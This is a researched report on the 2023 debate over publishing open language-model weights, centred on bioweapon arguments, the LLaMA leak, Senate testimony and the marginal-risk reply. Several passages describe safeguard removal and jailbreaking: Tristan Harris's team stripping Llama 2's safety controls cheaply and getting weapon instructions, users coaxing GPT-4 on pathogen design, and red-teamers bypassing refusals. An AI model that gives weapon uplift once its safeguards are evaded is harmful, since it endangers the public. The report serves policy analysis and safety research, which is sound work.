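# Bioweapon arguments in the 2023 dispute over open AI model weights, and the open-source response

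## Open model weights and how the dispute began

In 2023 AI researchers, companies, biosecurity groups and legislators disagreed over whether developers should publish the weights of large language models, the files that let anyone run such a model on their own computers. People who wanted restrictions warned that open publication would eventually help someone make a biological weapon. Open-source developers and many academics replied that most of the relevant information was already on the internet, so the risk should be judged by how much a published model added. The dispute centred on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, because it released two models that year, LLaMA in February and Llama 2 in July. By August 2026, Chinese startups led in openly published models, and their best ones rivalled the top American systems, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions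 open-weight push* (2026).

### What model weights are

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly small amount of code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines the weights as the values that specify how the model turns an input into an output. The developer sets these values by training the model, which means repeatedly having it predict the next word in a huge body of text and adjusting the weights after its errors until the predictions are good.

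Training accounts for nearly all the expense of a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues estimate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the computing for the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Seger and colleagues put the cost of the most advanced models of 2023 at $10 million to $100 million. The finished weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and the code for running them is easy to write. Anyone who has the weights therefore has most of what they need to use the model, though the largest models still require expensive hardware.

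A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model only through a service, as with ChatGPT. The user sends text to the company's computers and gets a reply, and the company can log the exchange, filter it or close the account. A model available only this way is called closed. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model wherever they like, without sending anything to the developer.

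In 2023 most people called open-weight models "open source", a term that still causes confusion. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anybody use it for any purpose. Many open-weight models come without their training data or training code, and some restrict how they can be used. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and barred everyone from using its outputs to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected to Meta's use of the term. These restrictions hardly matter to the argument about weapons, because a licence would not deter someone planning mass murder.

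### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer cannot take back model weights once other people have downloaded them. It can ask the main download sites to remove a model, but existing copies will still work, and people can pass them along through file-sharing networks. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model on their own computers. Kapoor and colleagues note that some users run open-weight models on commercial hosting services instead, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with those hosts.

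Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to fix. When the operator of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it changes the copy on its servers and every user has the new version. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch. As Seger and colleagues point out, someone who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

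Much of the appeal of having a model's weights is being able to alter the model. A hospital or university can adapt it to its own work without sharing its data, using fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model at far less than the original cost. Third parties with the weights can also cheaply remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests. A developer's safeguards, the training and filters that produce those refusals, are therefore much less effective after an open release.

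A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. The asymmetry is a reason for caution when the stakes are high and the capabilities uncertain, but it doesn't establish how high the stakes are for any particular model. Waiting also hurts researchers who need the weights and smaller firms that, without them, must depend on a few large ones. Closed models also carry risks, because determined users get past their safeguards often enough that Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe.

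### Marginal risk and uplift

Two terms run through the whole dispute, and each has a homely equivalent.

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search, and they built a framework for judging misuse research around this idea. A new knife shop on a street that already has five, for example, adds almost no risk, because anyone who wanted a knife could already buy one next door. If the five older shops refuse to serve children and the new one serves everybody, it adds more risk, though the knives are the same. It matters a good deal whether open models are being compared with closed models or with existing technologies, and writers on both sides have often left this unstated.

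Uplift can be measured by comparing people who have extra help with people who don't. For example, ten people might assemble a flat-pack wardrobe using web search, while another ten assemble the same wardrobe using web search and a carpenter's advice by phone. If six people in the first group finish and nine in the second, the carpenter's uplift is three. Studies of AI and biology replace the carpenter with a language model and call the people without it the internet-only group. These studies come closest to testing marginal risk directly, but they cover only part of the question. Doing better on a test task is far from making a weapon, and a trial with a closed model measures what AI adds to web search, not what publishing the weights adds.

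### The LLaMA leak, February to March 2023

Meta planned to share its first LLaMA model only with approved applicants. *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, offered the model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight), under a noncommercial licence. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. The company argued that few researchers could afford to train or run such models, and that this was slowing work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. It said it would vet applicants to help prevent misuse.

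The arrangement held for about a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quoted an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, who had compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and it appears to have sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one request, sent to the code-hosting site GitHub, was based on copyright. The model stayed in circulation even though Meta wanted it back and had a legal claim to it, a clear demonstration that such a leak is irreversible.

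The fears people voiced that month were mostly about nuisance and crime. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also mentioned spam, along with disinformation, malware and instructions for explosives. The reports by CyberScoop, The Verge and Vice do not mention biological weapons. The broadest warning came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that nobody knew the full capabilities of these models, so each wide release was another chance for someone to find a dangerous capability. He observed that policy discussions were already turning to control over models and the computers that train them.

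Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who later worked on the marginal-risk paper, were calmer. They wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. LLaMA was also awkward to use because it had not been trained for conversation. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. But the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

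### The senators' letter of 6 June

Three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They were the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). In their opening sentence, they raised concerns about "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms". They later cited pornographic deepfakes, obscene material involving children, self-harm, antisemitism and cybercrime. Their main evidence was that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT declined the same request.

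The senators' five-page letter does not contain the words "biology", "pathogen", "weapon", "chemical" or "nuclear". The closest the senators came to raising biological risks was a general question about whether Meta had a policy for withholding models that were "highly capable of performing particular tasks".

The case against open weights existed before anyone in Congress tied it to bioweapons, at least in this exchange. Blumenthal and Hawley already argued that operators can update a centralised model in response to abuse, while a model like LLaMA, once released, will always be available to people who want to do harm. Those who later warned about bioweapons applied the same reasoning to a far worse harm. The senators also conceded several points to supporters of openness. They called open-source software an extraordinary resource for science, accepted that outside scrutiny can help build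 safeguards, and worried about a few firms dominating the field. Their main criticism was that Meta seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment for a spread it should have foreseen, and they asked for its records by 15 June.

Open-source developers took the letter as a threat. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open alternative to LLaMA, told VentureBeat that spammers had cheaper tools and would not bother with a language model. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together, but gave no evidence. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, gave a more substantial reply. He accepted that people could misuse LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but said that it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since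 published a better one than LLaMA. He thought it made little difference whether Meta released LLaMA. This is in effect an argument about marginal risk. It is persuasive about one model in June 2023, but every publisher can point to other publishers' models in the same way, so the argument could excuse any release.

### Llama 2 and Meta's reasons, 18 July

Six weeks after the letter, Meta went further than it had in February and released Llama 2 to the general public, free for research and most commercial use, with weights in three sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Meta (2023) mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model and gave two main reasons for opening the second. Businesses, startups and researchers would get tools they could not afford to build, and openness would be safer because a large community would test the models, find faults and fix them quickly. *Mark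 Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) quotes Zuckerberg's own post, in which he said he believed a more open ecosystem would unlock more progress.

The argument that open weights improve safety comes from ordinary software, where many people inspecting the code do find bugs. It applies only partly to open models, because outsiders could study Llama 2 closely, but a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

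Meta had prepared this release more carefully than the last. More than 350 people tried to provoke harmful output from the models, and the company held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it enough. Biological weapons came up briefly this time. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report specific tests of whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and say the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". "Marginal" here means slight and implies no comparison with the internet. They give no scores and do not describe the tasks, so an outsider could not check the finding. The fields of expertise they name among the testers range from cybersecurity and election fraud to creative writing, but do not include biology. They also don't mention testing a copy with its safety training removed, the version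 critics had most reason to fear.

A better reason for calm was that Llama 2 was not very capable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest version scored 68.9, just below the 70.0 of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and far below the 86.4 of GPT-4. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar argument in an interview for Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama*. He said that Llama 2 was not a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, and that the issues found in the weapons tests were "very marginal" and easy to mitigate. Axios also reported a worry, which it attributed to government experts, that free and powerful models open to re-engineering could hasten the arrival of genetically engineered bioweapons. Within days, that worry was raised at a Senate hearing.

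### Two mixed camps

In March, The Verge divided the participants into "openers" and "closers", while noting that everyone fell somewhere on a spectrum. The labels are convenient but obscure the differences within each group.

Companies that sold closed models were among those who favoured restriction. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in March that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Clark worked for a competitor of OpenAI. Researchers in AI governance, whose commercial interest was less obvious, made a similar but narrower case. Seger and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, wrote that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. They were concerned about some highly capable models that they expected in the near future, and they wanted developers to withhold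 those at least at first.

The defenders of openness ranged from Meta, which was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, to nonprofit labs, startups and university scientists with nothing to sell. They did not believe that every model should be public. Clegg wrote the week before the Llama 2 release that safety sometimes required a closed model. Biderman criticised the LLaMA leak, arguing that breaking the terms of a good-faith release makes the next one less likely. Kapoor and colleagues, including co-authors from Meta, EleutherAI, GitHub and several universities, surveyed the evidence in early 2024. They found the research on bioweapons insufficient to establish a marginal risk, but concluded that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made of real people without their consent.

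The two groups also read each other's drafts. Biderman and Peter Cihon of GitHub co-authored the Kapoor paper, and Seger and her colleagues thank both of them for comments on theirs. The overlap has grown since then. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, wrote the 2026 framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability levels that trigger concern before a release should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

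## How the bioweapon warning was put to lawmakers in 2023

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI on 25 July 2023, a week after the release of Llama 2. Its leaders had not mentioned biology when they wrote to Meta in June. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) presented biological weapons as the senators' main worry at the hearing, although it also dealt at length with elections, privacy, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan contractors.

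Three witnesses testified, and all three wanted regulation. Dario Amodei was the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to a closed model called Claude. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley. None of them represented Meta or open-source developers, and none was a specialist in biological weapons.

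### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as existing problems, and loss of control over AI systems as a more distant one. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the risk that, in two to three years, models might be good enough at science to help people cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology.

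He wrote that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had studied whether AI systems could supply it, and found that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He added that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing pieces if developers did not put appropriate guardrails in place.

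Amodei left the condition about guardrails out of his spoken statement, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the testimony beforehand, also left it out when he said the most severe biological dangers were two years away, perhaps less. Later he described an AI that could develop a pandemic virus on its own, rather than a person misusing a chatbot. He suggested that the witnesses all thought such systems were perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio answered that it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

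The developer of a closed model can try to meet the condition, but other people can strip the safeguards from published weights. Amodei said that even if responsible developers succeeded, someone could steal a model, build one, or repurpose an open one "if powerful enough open-source models become available". The warning about open weights therefore depended on two forecasts, that closed models would become dangerous without safeguards and that open models would then catch up.

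Amodei explained the extrapolation only in outline. He measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates imply that power would grow about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the forecast period. This range is very wide, and it describes the inputs to a model. Amodei did not say how much more input a model would need before it could reliably supply a step that it was getting wrong in 2023. The forecast could still have been right, but "straightforward" seems too strong a description.

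When Senator Hawley asked for one or two recommendations, Amodei said he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" for having restraints in place. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* later reported that the company's newest model had given novices some help with planning, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Bengio distinguished less carefully between present and future risks. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) called deliberate misuse "already a possibility with present systems" and mentioned that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens. This is evidence that people could get around the safeguards of GPT-4, a closed model, in 2023, but it doesn't show how much risk publishing weights would add.

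### The tests behind the forecast

The day after the hearing, Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a short account of the research Amodei had relied on. It describes six months of red teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model. The company spent more than 150 hours on this with leading biosecurity experts. They used a private interface without the monitoring and enforcement that applied to the public, learned how to get past the model's refusals, and evaluated its output. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests from the work.

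Anthropic's main finding was that the best models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. They did so infrequently in most of the areas studied and more often in others, which the company did not name. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to improve them further. It also found that fairly simple changes to training, along with output filters, made harmful answers less likely, and it had added both to its public model.

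Anthropic also made a claim about marginal risk, though it didn't use the term. It thought that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with internet access alone, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Anthropic had yet to test this by comparing the model with a search engine, a study it wanted to run and called very important. The published account mentions no internet-only group, so the claim seems to have rested on expert judgement.

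Nobody outside Anthropic could check that judgement, because the company withheld the details as too sensitive. It had a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, which might have helped someone seeking to do harm. But it also didn't release overall scores, or the number of experts and how far they agreed, which it could probably have done without much danger. Amodei said that the officials he had already briefed found the results "disquieting". He offered any senator a private briefing, though a senator who wasn't a biologist would still have had to take the company's word for most of it.

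In November, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) identified the testers as Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm hired by Anthropic. Its managing director, Rocco Casagrande, said that language models were far better at science than he had expected. Matsakis also spoke to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. She doubted that an AI model could replace the practical skill people acquire in a laboratory. The two opinions are compatible, since Casagrande was talking about models' scientific knowledge and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about what an attacker must be able to do. Anthropic declined to tell Matsakis anything more about its findings.

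The company mentioned open weights in one sentence. It suspected that, without new kinds of protection, people could extract harmful capabilities from models adapted from openly available weights if the original models were capable enough. It reported no tests of open-weight models.

### What the witnesses said about open models

Blumenthal raised open models near the end of the hearing, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Bengio said he had been a staunch advocate of open source for his whole career. He thought only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous, but that publishing that code opened the door to "all the bad actors", who would need little expertise or computing power. He quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if nuclear bombs were software.

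Blumenthal thought the comparison was apt. But it assumes that a given language model is dangerous enough to be classed with a bomb, which was the point people disagreed about. The comparison does show that openness has a limit, since hardly anyone would publish a working bomb, but that was not really in dispute.

Amodei saw room for open models of small and medium size. He said that even for the largest ones released so far, "the risks are relatively limited", and "construed very narrowly, I'm not sure I have an objection". But he said companies would be on "a very dangerous path" if they kept releasing bigger models, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once other people have it. He acknowledged that someone might find a way to release weights with guardrails that were harder to remove, and wanted supporters of openness to work on that problem. He also objected to calling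 models "open source" when large companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train them.

A week after Llama 2 came out, the CEO of Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, told the Senate that the open models of the day carried limited risk. The summary that Blumenthal's office published the next day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quotes his remark about a very dangerous path but omits the concession before it.

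Russell applied the nuclear analogy to liability. He imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, with a label advising customers not to put more than three ounces in one place. If somebody bought several pounds and made a bomb, he said, the label would not free the company from liability. He told the open-source community to start thinking about whether it should be liable for releasing things that are "ripe for misuse". The argument works well against licences such as Meta's, whose lists of forbidden uses resemble the label on the uranium. It is weaker in other respects, because enriched uranium is extremely hard to get elsewhere and has no household use, whereas Meta could point to rival models and to a great many harmless users.

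The most direct call to stop publishing weights came much earlier in the afternoon, when Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election. Bengio replied that anyone could take a published model and cheaply fine-tune it to act as an internet troll. He said one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pre-trained large models", which government could ensure because so few companies were able to make them. He was objecting to models of the kind already available, whereas the case against open release on weapons grounds was mostly about models that did not yet exist.

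### The exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg

Seven weeks later, on 13 September, someone made a claim about weapons and an existing open model at the first AI Insight Forum. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had invited more than 20 technology executives, advocates and researchers to the Capitol for the private meeting, and more than two-thirds of the Senate attended. Each speaker had three minutes (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*).

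One of the speakers was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who was best known for campaigning against the harms of social media. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald, Harris told the room that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the altered model had then answered prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, who was also there, retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Post attributed the exchange to two unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

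Business Insider, citing two senators who were present and another person familiar with the forum, reported that the weapon was anthrax and that Zuckerberg said anyone looking for such a guide could find one on YouTube. Harris replied that such guides did not come up on YouTube and that, even if they did, they would not match the level of detail Llama 2 gave. One senator remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, but the meeting went straight on to the next speaker.

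Politico gave a third version in March 2024, in which Zuckerberg drew laughter by finding the information through a web search. That version would make the exchange a small victory for him, whereas Harris had the last word in Business Insider's account.

In each account, Zuckerberg answered by pointing to what was already public. It is unclear from the accounts whether he meant YouTube or the web in general, whether he actually searched, and what he found if he did. The session was closed, so there is no public recording to check against the anonymous descriptions of it. Senators could not question the speakers that morning, so they could not ask Harris for the text or Zuckerberg for the link. Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters about the restriction.

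Harris had made two claims. The first, that a small team could cheaply remove Llama 2's safeguards, is easy to believe. The second, that the altered model gave instructions for a weapon, matters only if the instructions were right, which even a perfect transcript would not settle. Neither the Post nor Business Insider mentions that a biologist checked them. There was some reason for doubt, since Amodei had testified in July that current systems filled in the difficult steps unreliably, and Llama 2 was well behind the best of those systems. A language model can write a fluent and detailed recipe that doesn't work, and a reader without training would find it as frightening as one that does.

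Zuckerberg's reply had gaps as well. Amodei had told the Senate that certain steps were not on Google. If that was true, a web search could match Llama 2's answer only if the answer left out those steps or got them wrong. This is quite possibly what happened, and it would have been reassuring about Llama 2, but not about a later model that got the steps right. Zuckerberg's reply also left out the labour involved in searching. A person who finds scattered information still has to judge which pieces are reliable and fit them together, and a model might help with that even if every piece is public.

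Zuckerberg's opening remarks had not mentioned biology. In the prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he described Meta as "not zealots" about openness and defended open release as responsible "based on where the technology is now". He said Meta would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence, and that it worked with cloud providers to add filters to the versions that "most people will actually use". This is a sensible way to protect ordinary customers, but it does little to stop someone who downloads the weights to avoid the filters.

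Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that some things were fine to open-source but that some future ones might not be. Amodei and, in principle, Zuckerberg took a similar view, and all three accepted that a sufficiently capable model should stay closed. Zuckerberg put the line near superintelligence, but Amodei thought models might become dangerous in biology within two or three years, probably long before superintelligence. They also differed on who should decide. Harris complained that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'", and Amodei and Bengio, who both wanted mandatory checks before release, sided with him.

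### What the speakers asked for

Everyone at the forum raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, but they agreed much less about how. Jalonick and O'Brien report broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, while IBM opposed licensing. The proposals made that summer would also have had very different effects on a company that wanted to publish its weights.

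Amodei mainly asked lawmakers to require new models to pass a series of safety tests before release, including some run by third parties and government security experts. Misuse of biology would be among the first priorities. He warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Such a rule would block an open release only if the model failed, and by Amodei's own estimate of the risk so far, Llama 2 would probably have passed on biology. The result would also depend heavily on which version the examiners tested. For an open-weight model, they would need to test copies with the safeguards removed, but Amodei did not specify this.

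Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, including any that helped terrorists build biological weapons. Amodei agreed that a recall mechanism made sense in case the tests turned out to be wrong. A recall could work well for a closed model but would come too late for published weights, though the threat of one might make a company hesitate before publishing.

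Liability would have left Meta free to publish its model weights but made it pay for any harm that resulted. However, someone else would have altered the model and committed the attack. Mackenzie Arnold warned in a written statement, published by both Schumer's office and the legal research group LawAI, that courts might treat such acts as breaking the chain of causation between developer and victim. He recommended strict liability for harm from biological weapons, so that victims could recover damages without proving carelessness. Strict liability might well deter a rich company, but it would have less effect on a small laboratory or a foreign startup, and no company could pay for all the damage from a pandemic.

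Bengio's licensing proposal would most clearly have prevented open publication. Above a "critical threshold of competency", only licensed people and organisations would have had access to source code and trained models. Developers cannot restrict weights to licence holders once they are on a public website, so any model above the threshold would have had to stay closed. Bengio did not say where the threshold lay, and Llama 2 may have been below it. He recognised that licensing could concentrate power in a few corporations, which Hawley had called "the true nightmare" in his opening remarks. To counter this, he wanted a substantial share of the licensed organisations to be bound to serve the public good.

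In early September, a few days before the forum, Blumenthal and Hawley combined several of these ideas in a short outline called the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. People harmed by AI would be able to sue, and Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, would not apply to AI companies.

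Under the framework, a regulator could have stopped an open-weight release by refusing a licence, although open weights were not banned outright. The decision would have depended largely on how the regulator judged a developer that could no longer monitor its own model. The proposed export controls and similar restrictions might have mattered more, because the senators wanted to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries, and people in those countries can also download a model that is openly available.

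The framework outlined legislation but lacked the definitions that would have settled such cases. A year later, David Evan Harris (not the Harris at the forum) praised the committee's "promising framework" before the same subcommittee and said he earnestly hoped its members' proposals would become law (Harris, 2024, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*).

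## The argument for withholding weights and the marginal-risk reply

At the hearing and the forum, the case for keeping powerful models closed came out in fragments, often with an analogy to bombs or uranium. Seger and colleagues gave the fullest written version in 2023. Their paper also covers cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, but the part that concerns biology comes down to five premises:

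1. A sufficiently capable model will help people without expert training make a biological weapon.
2. The model's refusals do not survive release, because anyone who has the weights can remove them.
3. Release is irreversible.
4. A few attackers are enough to do great damage.
5. The damage could be extreme, with tens of thousands of deaths or more.

If all five hold for a model, its developer should keep the weights private, "at least initially", as Seger and colleagues put it.

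All five premises are empirical, but the evidence for them varies widely. The LLaMA leak had already shown that nobody can recall weights once they are out, and Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to stop users from removing a released model's refusals. They thought users could also add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning, though this takes suitable data, computing power and more skill than removing a filter.

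Whether a few attackers are enough depends on the weapon. A toxin harms only the people it reaches, so the damage grows with the attacker's effort, but a contagious virus keeps spreading without further effort. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic (Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*), so estimates of the damage come from natural epidemics. Most of the dispute was about the remaining premise, that models help non-experts.

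The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, because people have to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against nearly certain benefits. Seger and colleagues tried to make the choice easier by listing other ways to get those benefits. A developer could release a model in stages, let vetted researchers download it, or build a service that lets them fine-tune it under supervision. They admitted that these substitutes have shortcomings. For example, a company that picks its own researchers may favour friendly ones.

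They also reported that the cost of matching GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, fell from at least $4.6 million to about $450,000 in a little over two years. If costs keep falling like that, withholding a model can delay others from getting an equivalent but can't prevent it. The delay is useful if governments use it to improve their defences. Seger and colleagues accepted this, and expected some models to become safe to publish as society grew more resilient.

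Seger and colleagues had already included the idea of marginal risk in their paper under another name. They borrowed a list of questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about whether publishing a piece of knowledge favours attackers or defenders. One of these is "counterfactual possession", or how likely an attacker is to get the knowledge anyway. Publishing software flaws usually favours defenders, because attackers would probably find the flaws themselves and a patch is quick to make and distribute. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable AI models would favour attackers. But they did not work through counterfactual possession for biology, which would have meant asking what an attacker could already learn from a library.

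### The substitution and blocker tests

The blogger 1a3orn took up that question in *Propaganda or Science* (November 2023), following every citation about biological risk in the Seger paper and judging each by two tests. The substitution test requires evidence that a model gives people information they could not easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. The blocker test requires evidence that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for instance, is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks.

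By these standards 1a3orn found the citations weak. Seger and colleagues had cited a test in which GPT-4 re-engineered harmful compounds, but OpenAI itself had reported that those compounds were publicly available online. They had also cited a tester who used GPT-4 to order a novel molecule, but the molecule was related to a cancer drug, and the tester had first connected the model to several specialised chemistry tools. Anthropic's statements addressed the comparison with the internet but gave conclusions without data. 1a3orn counted them as "more than zero evidence" but too little to base a law on. One cited paper described its own concerns as largely speculative. The only experiment in the chain of citations, run at MIT, had no comparison group that used only the internet.

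This is a good criticism of the footnotes, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. 1a3orn said so in the comments below the post, describing it as a critique of the state of the argument and not a case against ever restricting open models.

Someone who worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered a different explanation for the thin evidence. The commenter said that researchers in the field often have findings they think would be dangerous to publish, and that their confidence rests partly on these findings. The commenter also conceded that a person misled by a secret example is still wrong. In what seems a fair demand, 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence must be especially open about everything else and should pay trusted opponents to check the work.

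1a3orn was also suspicious of the funding, because one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had supported most of the groups that were citing one another. A commenter pointed out that the foundation had also funded the institute behind the paper 1a3orn relied on for the blocker test.

### Six steps applied to biology

Three months later, Kapoor and colleagues set out a fuller, six-step procedure, adapted from how computer-security specialists analyse threats. They applied it to two kinds of misuse, the automated search for software flaws and the making of sexual images without consent. For biosecurity they only graded an existing study, but the steps can be applied there fairly easily.

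An analyst starts by identifying the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. "Bioterrorism" is too broad a category for this. Righetti distinguishes between amateurs with a home laboratory, small teams of trained biologists, well-funded groups and states. Righetti also separates contagious viruses from agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. A chatbot adds little to a state programme, which already employs experts. An amateur has more to gain from a chatbot but is also more likely to fail for other reasons.

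Judging by the record, the risk that exists without open models has been low so far. Righetti cites a count of biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in all. He nonetheless puts the current chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year, because a long run of small attacks is weak evidence of how likely a rare and very large one is.

The third step is to consider existing defences. Many companies that make custom DNA check what customers order, police watch for suspicious activity, and health services can detect outbreaks and vaccinate against some diseases. These measures work the same way whether the attacker learned from a model or a textbook. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about email filters, which catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

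The analyst asks for evidence of marginal risk only after that, and the answer depends on what open models are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compared language models with the internet and noted that the models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information was publicly available. They also cited two early trials in which models had not significantly improved people's access to it. The comparison with closed models is harder. 1a3orn guessed that people could phrase more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions innocently, in which case a closed model would answer them too. If so, withholding weights would help mainly by keeping people from getting answers to the remaining questions and from fine-tuning a model for bioweapons work.

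The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Software companies can often patch a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. This difference supports the argument for caution. However, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that stronger measures against biological attacks might be those that apply after an attacker has obtained the information. Governments can, for example, tighten checks on DNA orders even after a model is public.

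Finally, the analyst has to state uncertainties and assumptions. In biology these include how fast models will improve, how many people want to cause an epidemic, and how much of the difficulty of causing one comes from a lack of knowledge. Few of the speakers in Washington had stated any of these.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to grade seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study among the seven, which was the second of the MIT exercises, dealt at least partly with the threat and with existing defences, but not with existing risk, marginal risk, new defences or uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot demonstrate an increased risk by itself.

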